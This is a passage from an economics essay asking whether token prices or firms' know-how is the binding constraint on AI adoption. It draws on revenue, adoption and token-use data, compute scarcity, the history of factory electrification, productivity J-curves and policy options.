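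Patel also treats the AI companies' low revenue as proof of the models' low ability. But revenue would also be low if firms were slow to learn how to use the models, so his argument assumes the point in dispute. The growth of revenue is better evidence for his view. In 2025 he put revenue four orders of magnitude below what human-level models would earn. In a later essay, *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, he reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold in a year and would probably reach $100–150 billion by the end of 2026. Even with OpenAI's $50 billion added, that is still about two orders of magnitude below what human-level models would earn. Most firms can't have reorganised that quickly, so better models probably explain much of the growth, along with metered billing. However, most of the two companies' business revenue comes from the top 1% of firms, which suggests that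 better models mainly raised spending by firms that already knew how to use them.

### How software differs from a new employee

Firms can hire quickly because other people have already built the institutions that hiring depends on. When a firm hires an accountant, it knows roughly what the qualification means, which records accountants usually see and who is responsible for false accounts. Hiring is slow when those institutions don't recognise a newcomer. A surgeon who moves abroad, however skilled, usually can't operate until a licensing body approves their training.

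Firms that deploy an agent have to settle many of these questions themselves. Employees know they can lose their jobs or go to prison for stealing a customer list. A firm can't punish a model, and what it can recover from the supplier depends on the contract. Giving a model access is also riskier because a trick that fools one copy may work on every copy, whereas a fraudster who fools one clerk gets one payment. A careful firm might therefore give a model less access than a new clerk, even if the two were equally able.

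Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a broader version of this reply, known as "AI as Normal Technology". On this view, inventors find a new method, companies build products from it, people adopt them, and then organisations, laws and norms change to suit them. A more capable model speeds up the early steps, but the last one may still take decades.

These replies work better for surgery and banking than for writing advertisements, where nobody needs a licence and mistakes do little harm. Low use in such work could instead be due to missing ability or missing know-how. Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a response to an earlier essay by Patel, describes needing both, with the problem solved once the technology is ready and Mowshowitz has figured out how to make AI do the task.

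### What happened when better models came out

If model ability is the binding constraint, adoption should rise when better models appear and level off when they don't. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* seems to fit this pattern. The share of Ramp's customers paying for AI was flat at 45% in November 2025, after a rapid rise that had coincided with a large improvement in the models. Kharazian thought the effect of that improvement had faded, and that adoption would rise again only if models improved further or other firms copied early adopters' best uses. He considered such copying especially likely because adoption was still rising in retail, construction and manufacturing while it slipped in finance and technology.

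Adoption passed 50% by April 2026 and reached 56.8% in October, after better agents had become available. The timing favours the ability explanation, but we would also expect a gradual rise over 11 months if firms were copying each other. Ramp also changed its method in the summer, so the 45% and 56.8% aren't strictly comparable. The heaviest users were increasing their use much faster. The top 1% of firms raised spending per employee by 14.1% in a single month around the middle of the year.

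Demirer and colleagues compared total token use on OpenRouter with the dates of major model releases in 2025 and found that most releases did not change the trend. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, because customers switched to the better model without using noticeably more AI.

The clearest exceptions were two fast, cheap models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was not among the most capable models at its February release, but total use grew as its own use did. In late August, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a huge share of OpenRouter's tokens within a week, while use of the other leading models continued on trend. xAI had subsidised the price, and one popular coding app offered the model free. These cases suggest that price limited some developers' use more than model ability did. But xAI's partnerships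 with coding apps may also have brought in developers who had been buying their tokens elsewhere.

Demirer and colleagues' case studies may miss slower effects, because they cover about 20 days on either side of each release and a firm may need months to find work for a better model. Companies also released models so often that many small increases could look like a smooth trend. The results show that few releases had a large immediate effect, but steady improvement in models may still have driven much of the growth.

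Customers also mostly used models less able than the best one available. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on the index of ability, but about 90% of tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less. Model ability therefore probably didn't limit most of the work that customers were already giving to models. Token data don't measure how much other work customers held back because no model could do it.

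### A company with its own models

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is a useful test because it understands the models as well as anyone and doesn't pay retail prices for them. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of the laboratory's AI research and development as a whole, though AI had automated some parts of the work. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt's coverage of the report.

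Yet The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI writes 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers review the result. This share and the earlier figure can both be right, because a model may write every line of a change that an engineer planned and corrected.

The 88% is evidence that the models' ability is limited, since Google has little reason to employ engineers for work its models could do alone. But it probably overstates the limit, because steering includes deciding what to build, which a manager does even for an excellent employee. Google may also want people to check changes to important systems, however good the models become.

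Other evidence from AI companies is mixed. In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In September, Anthropic said publicly that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). That figure doesn't conflict with Google's 88%, because a person may still contribute to work that a model leads.

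An outside experiment by Epoch AI showed a clearer limit on model ability. Agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The results are early and cover a single technique, but a small budget or poor access to computing can't easily explain them.

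Inventing a training technique is much harder than most of what firms need. Google found ways to use AI for most of its new code despite the limits on what models can do alone. The median paying firm on Ramp could probably use AI much more before reaching the limits Google's engineers face.

### Work with little for a model to do

Some firms have little work suited to a model that produces text. A roofing company might have 12 employees who work equal hours, ten on roofs and two in the office. If the office workers spend half their time on quotations, e-mails and invoices, a model that did all of that work would take over about 8% of the company's hours.

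Relevance therefore limits how much AI a firm can use more than whether it can use any. Almost every firm writes something, but the roofers could never use as much AI per employee as a software company. If 80% of the software company's hours suited a model, that would be ten times the roofers' share, but the top 1% of firms on Ramp spend 600 times as much as the median firm. The type of work explains more of that gap, since an hour of programming with agents can use far more tokens than an hour of writing quotations.

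Researchers can't rely on survey answers of "not applicable" to identify firms without suitable work, but they could compare firms in the same trade. If roofing companies with similar work all use very little AI, relevance is probably the limit. If some use it for every quotation and others never do, the others have probably missed a useful application. Researchers could also record a firm's office tasks for a week and ask somebody who knows the models which of them AI could help with.

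A more convincing test would be to show a random half of the firms that called AI inapplicable how similar firms use it. If those firms still didn't use it, even with free access and help, their managers were probably right.

AI adoption rose in construction, retail and manufacturing in November 2025, which suggests that some firms in those industries had overlooked uses for it. A general improvement in the models doesn't easily explain the rise, because overall adoption was flat. But Ramp counts a firm as an adopter once it pays for AI, so the rise doesn't show that the new adopters found much use for it.

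Relevance can also change as models improve. Patel points out that people can learn to do useful work by operating today's robots remotely, so the missing part is the software to control them. For now, AI is irrelevant to most of the roofers' work because no model can do it.

### When suppliers run short of computing

In mid-2026 cloud companies said they couldn't meet demand. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected capacity to fall short in both 2026 and 2027. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, Alphabet, described the company as "supply constrained". The investor Tomasz Tunguz, who collected these statements, also quotes Jensen Huang of Nvidia as saying that cloud companies had sold out of Nvidia's chips. All three executives had reason to stress unmet demand, because they were justifying enormous investments or selling the chips.

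Market prices support the claim that computing is scarce. Patel reports that the spot price of computing, which customers pay to rent chips at short notice, had risen at least 40% since February. Even Google had less computing than it wanted, since it was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, about twice the spot price.

A supplier that runs short of computing capacity could raise its price until customers want only as much as it can provide. It can also keep the price down and limit how many tokens each customer may use per minute, or make requests wait. With these limits or delays, the posted price understates the constraint, because customers also face delays and some can't buy all they want at any price.

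For example, customers might want 150 billion tokens a day at $1 per million when the supplier can provide only 100 billion. With a price elasticity of −0.5, the price would have to rise to $2.25, more than double the posted price, to bring demand down to capacity. Part of this hidden cost is visible at Google Cloud, which charges more than three times as much for priority service as for work that can wait.

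Rationing also distorts the evidence on how use responds to price. If a supplier is already at full capacity, a price cut can't increase its sales, even if customers want to buy more. An economist who sees that use barely changed might wrongly conclude that price doesn't matter to customers.

The amount of agent work that AI chips could run grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026). Token use on OpenRouter grew faster, tripling in the six months to February 2026, a rate of ninefold a year. Comparing these growth rates overstates the shortage of computing, because OpenRouter may have been winning customers from other sellers and a token from a small model needs far less computing than one from a frontier model.

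AI companies also choose how much of their computing to sell. Patel estimates that OpenAI now spends about half or more of its computing budget on inference, up from a quarter in 2024, and needs much of the rest to train new models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing is outside the leading labs. A firm that reaches Anthropic's limits can therefore often buy a weaker model elsewhere.

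OpenAI's price cuts are evidence against a general shortage of computing. It cut Luna's price by 80% in the same month that Pichai and Jassy complained of limited capacity, and a supplier with no spare computing capacity has little reason to attract more use. The shortage was probably worst for frontier models and very large contracts. It would mostly have affected firms that run many agents, which are also the firms most likely to be limited by price. Firms whose employees hardly use their chatbot subscriptions wouldn't have noticed it.

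Better models could worsen the shortage. Patel calculates that if one advanced chip could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the spot price. Firms with less valuable uses for the chip would then have to pay more or stop. Patel expects the leading laboratories' computing to keep tripling each year for now, but one source of that growth, factory capacity previously used to make other devices, will begin to run out by the end of 2027. He acknowledges that earlier predictions of scarcity have often failed because people found ways to use less of the resource.

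### How better models replace know-how

A better model can reduce the need for know-how by succeeding more often without it. In the earlier example of a firm with 100,000 cases a year, know-how cost $200,000 a year and raised the success rate from 50% to 90%. Suppose a new model at the same price succeeds on 75% of cases without know-how and 92% with it.

| | Success rate | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|
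| Old model, no know-how | 50% | −$90,000 |
| Old model with know-how | 90% | −$10,000 |
| New model, no know-how | 75% | +$85,000 |
| New model with know-how | 92% | +$4,000 |

The firm can now deploy the model without the know-how it previously needed. The know-how would still be worth $119,000 a year to the firm, but that no longer covers its cost. A firm with more than about 168,000 cases would still gain by paying for it.

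Inference prices matter more to the smaller firm with the new model. With the old model and no know-how, a successful case had to be worth at least $5.80 to justify using AI. A 90% cut in inference prices would have lowered that minimum to $5.08, still well above the $4 the firm's cases are worth. With the new model, the same cut lowers the minimum from $2.87 to $2.39, so the firm can also use AI for less valuable work.

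Better models replace some kinds of know-how more easily than others. At the frozen-meals company, a better agent might search the shared drive and find the amendment to the cardboard contract even if nobody had filed it. It might also make few enough mistakes that a specialist could check fewer of its answers about prices. It still couldn't decide which managers may see what each factory pays for sugar. Once the agent can cancel a contract itself instead of just drafting the notice, the company also has to decide whether to let it.

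## How fast the economy changes under each answer

If cost is the binding constraint, firms adopt AI for new work about as fast as prices fall. If know-how is the constraint, the pace depends on how quickly firms learn and reorganise. The two timelines could differ by many years.

### Two timetables

Suppose models can already do a large set of tasks well enough, but each task is worth giving to a model only once tokens are cheap enough. The price has to fall only slightly for the least demanding tasks and 10,000-fold for the most demanding. Suppose also that each tenfold fall in price makes the same number of tasks worthwhile. If the price falls tenfold a year, a quarter of the tasks become worthwhile each year, and all of them within four years. If it falls threefold a year, the process takes a little over eight years. The effective price that Ramp's customers paid fell at a rate of roughly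 threefold a year between March and October 2026, while quality-adjusted prices have fallen faster.

Now suppose price is no obstacle, but only 5% of firms have begun to reorganise their work around AI. If their number grows by 40% a year, half of all firms will have begun in about seven years. If each reorganisation takes two years, half will have finished in about nine. Growth would probably slow as fewer firms were left to begin. If it followed a standard S-shaped curve starting at the same rate, half of firms would have begun after about eight years and 90% after 14 or 15.

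These numbers are illustrative. The 40% is close to the recent growth in the share of American firms with any AI use, which rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in 11 months. But starting to use AI is much easier than reorganising around it. Reaching half of firms would take nearly 13 years if the number of reorganising firms grew by only 20% a year, and just over three if it doubled every year.

A task moves to AI only when tokens are cheap enough and the firm is ready. If these conditions are independent, the share of work that AI does is the share for which tokens are cheap enough multiplied by the share in firms that are ready. The table uses the steady 40% growth and leaves out the time each reorganisation takes.

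| Years from now | Tasks cheap enough, price falling 3-fold a year | Tasks cheap enough, price falling 10-fold a year | Firms ready | Work AI does, 3-fold fall | Work AI does, 10-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 50% | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| 4 | 48% | 100% | 19% | 9% | 19% |
| 7 | 83% | 100% | 53% | 44% | 53% |

The slower process increasingly determines how fast AI's share of the work grows. With the tenfold fall in price, every task is cheap enough after four years, but AI does only 19% of the work because most firms aren't ready, and further price cuts wouldn't raise that share. Prices still matter in the early years, since a threefold fall each year would halve AI's share in year four. But if the number of ready firms also grew by 80% a year instead of 40%, AI would do 25% of the work by then.

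The true early shares would probably be higher than those in the table, because the firms that get ready first, such as software companies, often have the most work that is already cheap enough.

### How factories switched to electricity

Electric power is the standard example of a slow technology. The example comes from the economic historian Paul David, who compared computers with electric power in 1990 when he asked why computers had done so little for productivity. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, published by Faster, Please!, repeats some of the figures: in 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machines. Steam engines supplied about 80%, according to Devine (1983).

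*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electricity's share of factory power passed 50% in 1919 and approached 80% in 1929. By 1929, factories had been using electric motors for 45 years. The share took 19 years to rise from 5% to 50%, growing about 13% a year, a third of the rate in the know-how timetable.

The price of electricity explains part of the delay in electrifying factories. Electrification gained momentum only after 1914–17, when utilities' rates, adjusted for inflation, fell substantially. But David and Wright attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to the factories themselves. In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many owners first added electric motors that each turned one section of shaft for a group of machines. This saved some energy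 but barely changed the factory's layout.

The bigger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, use lighter, single-storey buildings, and stop one department without stopping the rest. An owner whose old plant still worked had little reason to scrap it, so the change came only when firms built new factories in the investment boom of the 1920s.

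Productivity in American manufacturing, measured as output relative to both labour and capital, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. David and Wright attribute only part of this increase to electricity. They also point to the end of mass immigration from Europe, real hourly wages that were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier, and employers who had begun to hire more carefully and keep workers longer.

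Neither cost nor know-how alone explains the pace of electrification. Cheaper power helped, but it produced large gains only in factories that had changed their layout, and the main obstacle to changing it was old equipment that still worked, rather than ignorance. Know-how mattered too. David and Wright note that Henry Ford's assembly methods spread quickly in the 1920s because Ford openly explained them. The start-ups that studied other firms' use of AI benefited from similar openness.

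### What computer users had to invent

The switch from mainframes to networks of smaller computers is a closer comparison, because it involved software and office work. Companies that sold mainframes soon suffered large falls in sales, profits and market value, but their customers took longer to switch. At first, corporate data centres kept adding mainframe capacity, though more slowly, while also installing smaller machines.

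Bresnahan and Greenstein tested several popular explanations for the delay: that suppliers had locked customers in, that companies' own computer departments had obstructed the change, and that users had misjudged what the new systems were worth. They found support for none of these and found evidence instead for co-invention, the work that users had to do themselves. No two of the tens of thousands of large systems were exactly alike, so a solution for one company rarely fitted the next without further work.

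Personal computers had meanwhile spread quickly through the same companies, because one person could use one without changing anybody else's job. AI adoption is split in a similar way. An employee can ask a chatbot to rewrite an e-mail this afternoon, while the frozen-meals company has to find its contract amendments and decide who may see sugar prices before factory managers can use a model directly.

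Users also tended to invent the most valuable applications last. Banks learned to automate routine records before they could build networks of cash machines. If firms have to learn about AI in a similar order, its early use for writing and editing may be a poor guide to its later uses.

### Why productivity may fall first

Firms that reorganise pay for it before they benefit, and national statistics can make the early years look worse than they are. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) names this pattern after the shape of measured productivity, which dips before it rises.

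Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce $10 million of output a year, and it takes five of them off their usual work for a year to redesign how the firm handles orders. Output falls to $9.5 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The five employees have produced a valuable new routine, but statisticians don't count it as output. When the routine later raises sales, they count the extra sales but not the asset that helped produce them, so productivity growth looks higher than it is. Once firms' spending on such assets becomes steady, the error disappears.

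Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate the size of these hidden assets from share prices. If investors value a company's computers at far more than they cost, the difference may reflect trained staff and good routines. They calculate that counting the hidden assets linked to computer hardware and software raises the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. This method could overstate the assets' value, since high share prices can also reflect market power or investors' optimism.

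American factories that adopted AI before ChatGPT seem to have suffered a real dip in productivity as well as a statistical one. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021 covering tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. Plants one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had 1.33% lower productivity. They also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers, all signs of a disrupted production process.

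When McElheran and colleagues used a method meant to isolate cause and effect, their estimate of the loss rose to about 44%. That figure applies only to businesses whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had enough expertise. Firms that would have adopted it anyway, such as digitally advanced ones, probably lost much less.

Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss was associated with dropping management practices that had worked well, such as lean production. Among younger plants, the heavier AI users had about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. These gains apply to businesses that survived, and the data don't show when the losses turned into gains. The technology also differed from chatbots, since a factory that installs a camera system to spot defects has to change its production line in a way that a firm buying chatbot subscriptions doesn't.

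The timetable depends partly on whether the dip is statistical or real. If statisticians are missing the value of what firms build, the economy is changing faster than the figures show. If firms really lose money at first, some will delay, and those short of cash may give up before the gains arrive.

### Will AI take decades too?

We can't cleanly separate the effects of price and know-how in the historical cases, because electricity and computing were getting cheaper while firms learned to use them. AI also differs from both in needing little new equipment. A factory owner had to put up a building to get the full benefit of electric motors, while a firm can rent a frontier model by the token. Pulito and colleagues, who also note that generative AI requires very little infrastructure at the firm, found that roughly half of the Danish firms they studied were using it by 2024, two years after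 ChatGPT's release.

In 2021, American manufacturers most often named cost and the lack of a suitable use as barriers to AI, followed by expertise (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*). Cost ranks much lower in the later surveys, which cover all kinds of business and include many firms thinking about chatbots. This is only a hint that equipment affects how much cost matters, because the surveys asked different questions.

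In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change. They expect AI to have effects as profound as electricity's, but over decades, because organisations, laws and habits adapt slowly, however fast the models improve.

Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 ways organisations use predictions about people to make decisions, such as setting insurance premiums, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why caution can be sensible. It did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its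 test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some applications, such as translation, have become much easier to build. For other work, they stress knowledge that nobody has written down. If a model can learn a firm's way of working only by trying things there, thousands of firms have to go through much the same process separately.

They also dispute that AI has spread unusually fast. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years, but a computer cost far more than a free chatbot. Most people also used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours in August 2024. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that almost a year after ChatGPT users got access to "thinking"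 models, fewer than 1% used one on a given day. This was partly because users had to select the model from a clumsy menu, and use rose sharply once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically.

These points are good evidence that access alone doesn't produce heavy use, but weaker evidence that the change will take decades. In the know-how timetable, "decades" means that the number of reorganised firms grows at about the same rate as electrification did, 13% a year, and history can't show that AI will spread at that rate. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, they won't necessarily continue as those of earlier technologies did.

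Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it helps build better successors. Google DeepMind's chief now calls this a major factor in the laboratory's progress. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly reply that better design can't remove obstacles outside the technology. A more capable model doesn't change who may sign a prescription, though it might shorten the months a hospital spends connecting the model to its records.

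### What could speed firms up

People who expect faster change say AI can do much of the integration work itself. Programming has changed. *November Inflection*, an article on software developer Martin Fowler's website, reports that the models released in November 2025 could suddenly handle much harder coding problems. It quotes Adam Tornhill, who has programmed for almost four decades and now directs AI agents instead of writing code by hand.

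This testimony comes from skilled programmers describing their own work, and writing code is only part of integration. Suppose a firm needs 12 months to deploy a model, four for programming and eight for collecting records, testing, agreeing on permissions and redesigning jobs. If agents cut the programming time by 90%, deployment still takes 8.4 months. If they also halve the remaining eight months, by searching shared drives and drafting tests, deployment takes 4.4 months. A useful study would time similar deployments with and without agents and record which steps got shorter.

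Suppliers have also begun to send their own engineers into client firms. On 11 May 2026, OpenAI announced a separate company for this work, the OpenAI Deployment Company (OpenAI, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield* reports that it has more than $4 billion from 19 investors and is buying Tomoro, a London consultancy whose clients include Tesco and Mattel. A week earlier, Anthropic announced a similar venture with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and another investment firm. Fortune (2026) reports that the venture has about $1.5 billion and will focus on mid-size businesses.

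The suppliers presumably wouldn't spend this much on engineers if they thought customers needed only cheaper tokens. But they also cut prices in the same year, so they may believe that both constraints bind, or that different customers face different ones. On-site engineers also make it harder for a client to switch to a rival's model, so suppliers have a reason to pay for them whichever constraint binds.

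They can reach only a limited number of firms. If a deployment takes three engineers for a year and each costs $300,000, the two ventures' $5.5 billion would pay for about 6,000 deployments. Client fees could pay for more, but the ventures would still have to find the engineers, and suppliers are competing for them. Monthly job advertisements for such engineers rose by more than 800% between January and September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Firms Send Engineers to Rescue Enterprise Pilots*. Engineers should get faster with practice, particularly if their clients are similar. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's venture will work with more than 2,000 companies that its investors own or advise, and some of those must have nearly identical billing or purchasing departments.

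A roofing company with two people in the office will probably get AI through its accounting software, since it won't get a resident engineer. The ventures could help indirectly if they turn what they learn at larger clients into products.

New firms can get around slow learning by building their work around AI from the start. In manufacturing, younger businesses lost less and grew more than older ones after adopting AI. Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* says that many of the best AI start-ups earn more than $1 million in revenue per employee. Sequoia invests in start-ups and is describing the best of them, so this is weak evidence about new firms in general. Revenue also includes money that goes to suppliers, so a start-up that earns $1 million per employee and pays $600,000 of it to a model supplier contributes only $400,000 of output per employee itself.

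Successful newcomers need time to displace older firms. If AI-built firms start with 1% of a market and their share grows by half every year, they take almost ten years to reach 50%. If their share doubles every year, they take between five and six. An advertising agency might lose its clients that quickly, but a hospital or an electricity company may have decades to adapt because a newcomer can't easily copy its licences, buildings and equipment.

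Of these three routes, AI-assisted integration could speed up the most firms, but its effect on the slowest steps is the least certain. Suppliers' engineers can help with those steps at a few thousand firms. New entrants avoid most of those steps, but only in markets that are easy to enter.

### From the pace of adoption to economic growth

Economists' forecasts of what AI will add to annual productivity growth range from 0.1% to 1.5% or even 2.5% in the studies that Cette and colleagues list. The forecasts rest on different assumptions about how much work AI can affect and how much it helps, but different assumptions about the pace of adoption can produce a wide range by themselves.

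The total productivity gain is roughly the share of working hours that involve AI multiplied by the gain per hour. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that AI use in 0.5–3.5% of working hours raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%, which implies that an hour with AI produces 25% more than an hour without it. If the share of hours involving AI eventually rises by 30 percentage points, productivity would be 7.5% higher, and the yearly gain depends on how long that rise takes.

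| Pace of adoption | Time taken | Extra productivity growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Price binds and falls tenfold a year | 4 years | 1.8% |
| Price binds and falls threefold a year | about 8 years | 0.9% |
| Know-how binds and spreads along the S-shaped curve | about 15 years | 0.5% |
| AI spreads about as slowly as factory electrification | about 30 years | 0.2% |

With the same technology and the same final gain, growth rates differ more than sevenfold depending on whether cost or know-how is the binding constraint. Forecasters who assume that firms adopt AI as soon as it is profitable are assuming that cost is the binding constraint, whether or not they mention know-how.

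The two answers also differ in timing, which the averages don't show. If price binds and tasks become worthwhile at a steady rate, the extra growth is about the same every year. If know-how binds, the extra growth in the S-curve example starts at 0.13% a year and peaks at about 0.66% in the eighth year. The cost of reorganising could push the early figure below zero. Small effects today would therefore be consistent with a large effect later, as they were with electricity, but also with a technology that never has much effect.

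In the survey of executives in four countries that Pulito and colleagues cite, over 90% of the firms that used AI reported no material effect so far on employment or productivity. Light use could explain this without a J-curve. If a firm's staff used AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, as the executives did, and produced 25% more in those hours, the firm's productivity would rise by about 0.9%, which few managers could distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation.

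Some of the gain may never reach the economy as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in competitive fields such as law, both sides may use AI to do more work against each other. If opposing lawyers each file twice as many motions, both are more productive, but their clients are no better off.

### What governments could do

A government that wants firms to use more AI could subsidise tokens or support training and better management. In the worked example, the firm with 100,000 cases a year would lose $50,000 a year without know-how even if tokens were free, so it would turn down a token subsidy of any size. If it could get know-how for $200,000 a year, it would be $10,000 short of breaking even, and slightly more than $10,000 a year in support for either tokens or training would make using AI profitable. The form of support matters most for firms that can't quickly buy the know-how they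 lack.

Token subsidies also lose their effect quickly when prices are falling. If the price falls threefold a year, a subsidy that halves it gives firms the lower price only seven or eight months early. If the price falls tenfold a year, they get it less than four months early. By comparison, if a training programme doubled the share of firms that had begun to reorganise from 5% to 10%, the share would reach half about two years sooner. Doubling it might be very expensive, though, and a few days of lectures are unlikely to be enough.

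A subsidy could still be useful as a trial. A small firm that gets $1,000 of free API use may discover a task worth automating, and the government would have paid for that discovery as well as the tokens. Universities and public laboratories may also have good work for agents but fixed budgets that don't cover it, in which case price does limit their use.

Governments have good reason to fund know-how that firms can share. Bresnahan and Greenstein found that some companies waited to switch from mainframes until the new technology had matured, possibly with the help of other companies' early experiments. A firm bears the whole cost of its failed experiment, while its competitors learn from it for free, so firms experiment less than would be best for them as a group. Governments could pay some early firms to publish what they tried, how often the model was wrong and what the whole project cost.

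Other policies affect how easily firms can reorganise. Cette and colleagues found that European industries used AI more where governments supported research and development, and less where regulation restricted competition among their suppliers. Industries with high staff turnover also used it less where rules on hiring and firing were strict. These are correlations, and job protection can also help adoption by giving employers and workers a reason to invest in training. Loosening it would therefore reduce workers' protection and might not speed up AI adoption.

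The binding constraint also affects how long workers have to prepare. If it is cost, many employers in a trade could start automating the same task within a few months, because a price cut reaches every firm on the same day. If it is know-how, the first firms to reorganise give the others some warning, and a government could use those first firms' experience to decide which workers need retraining.
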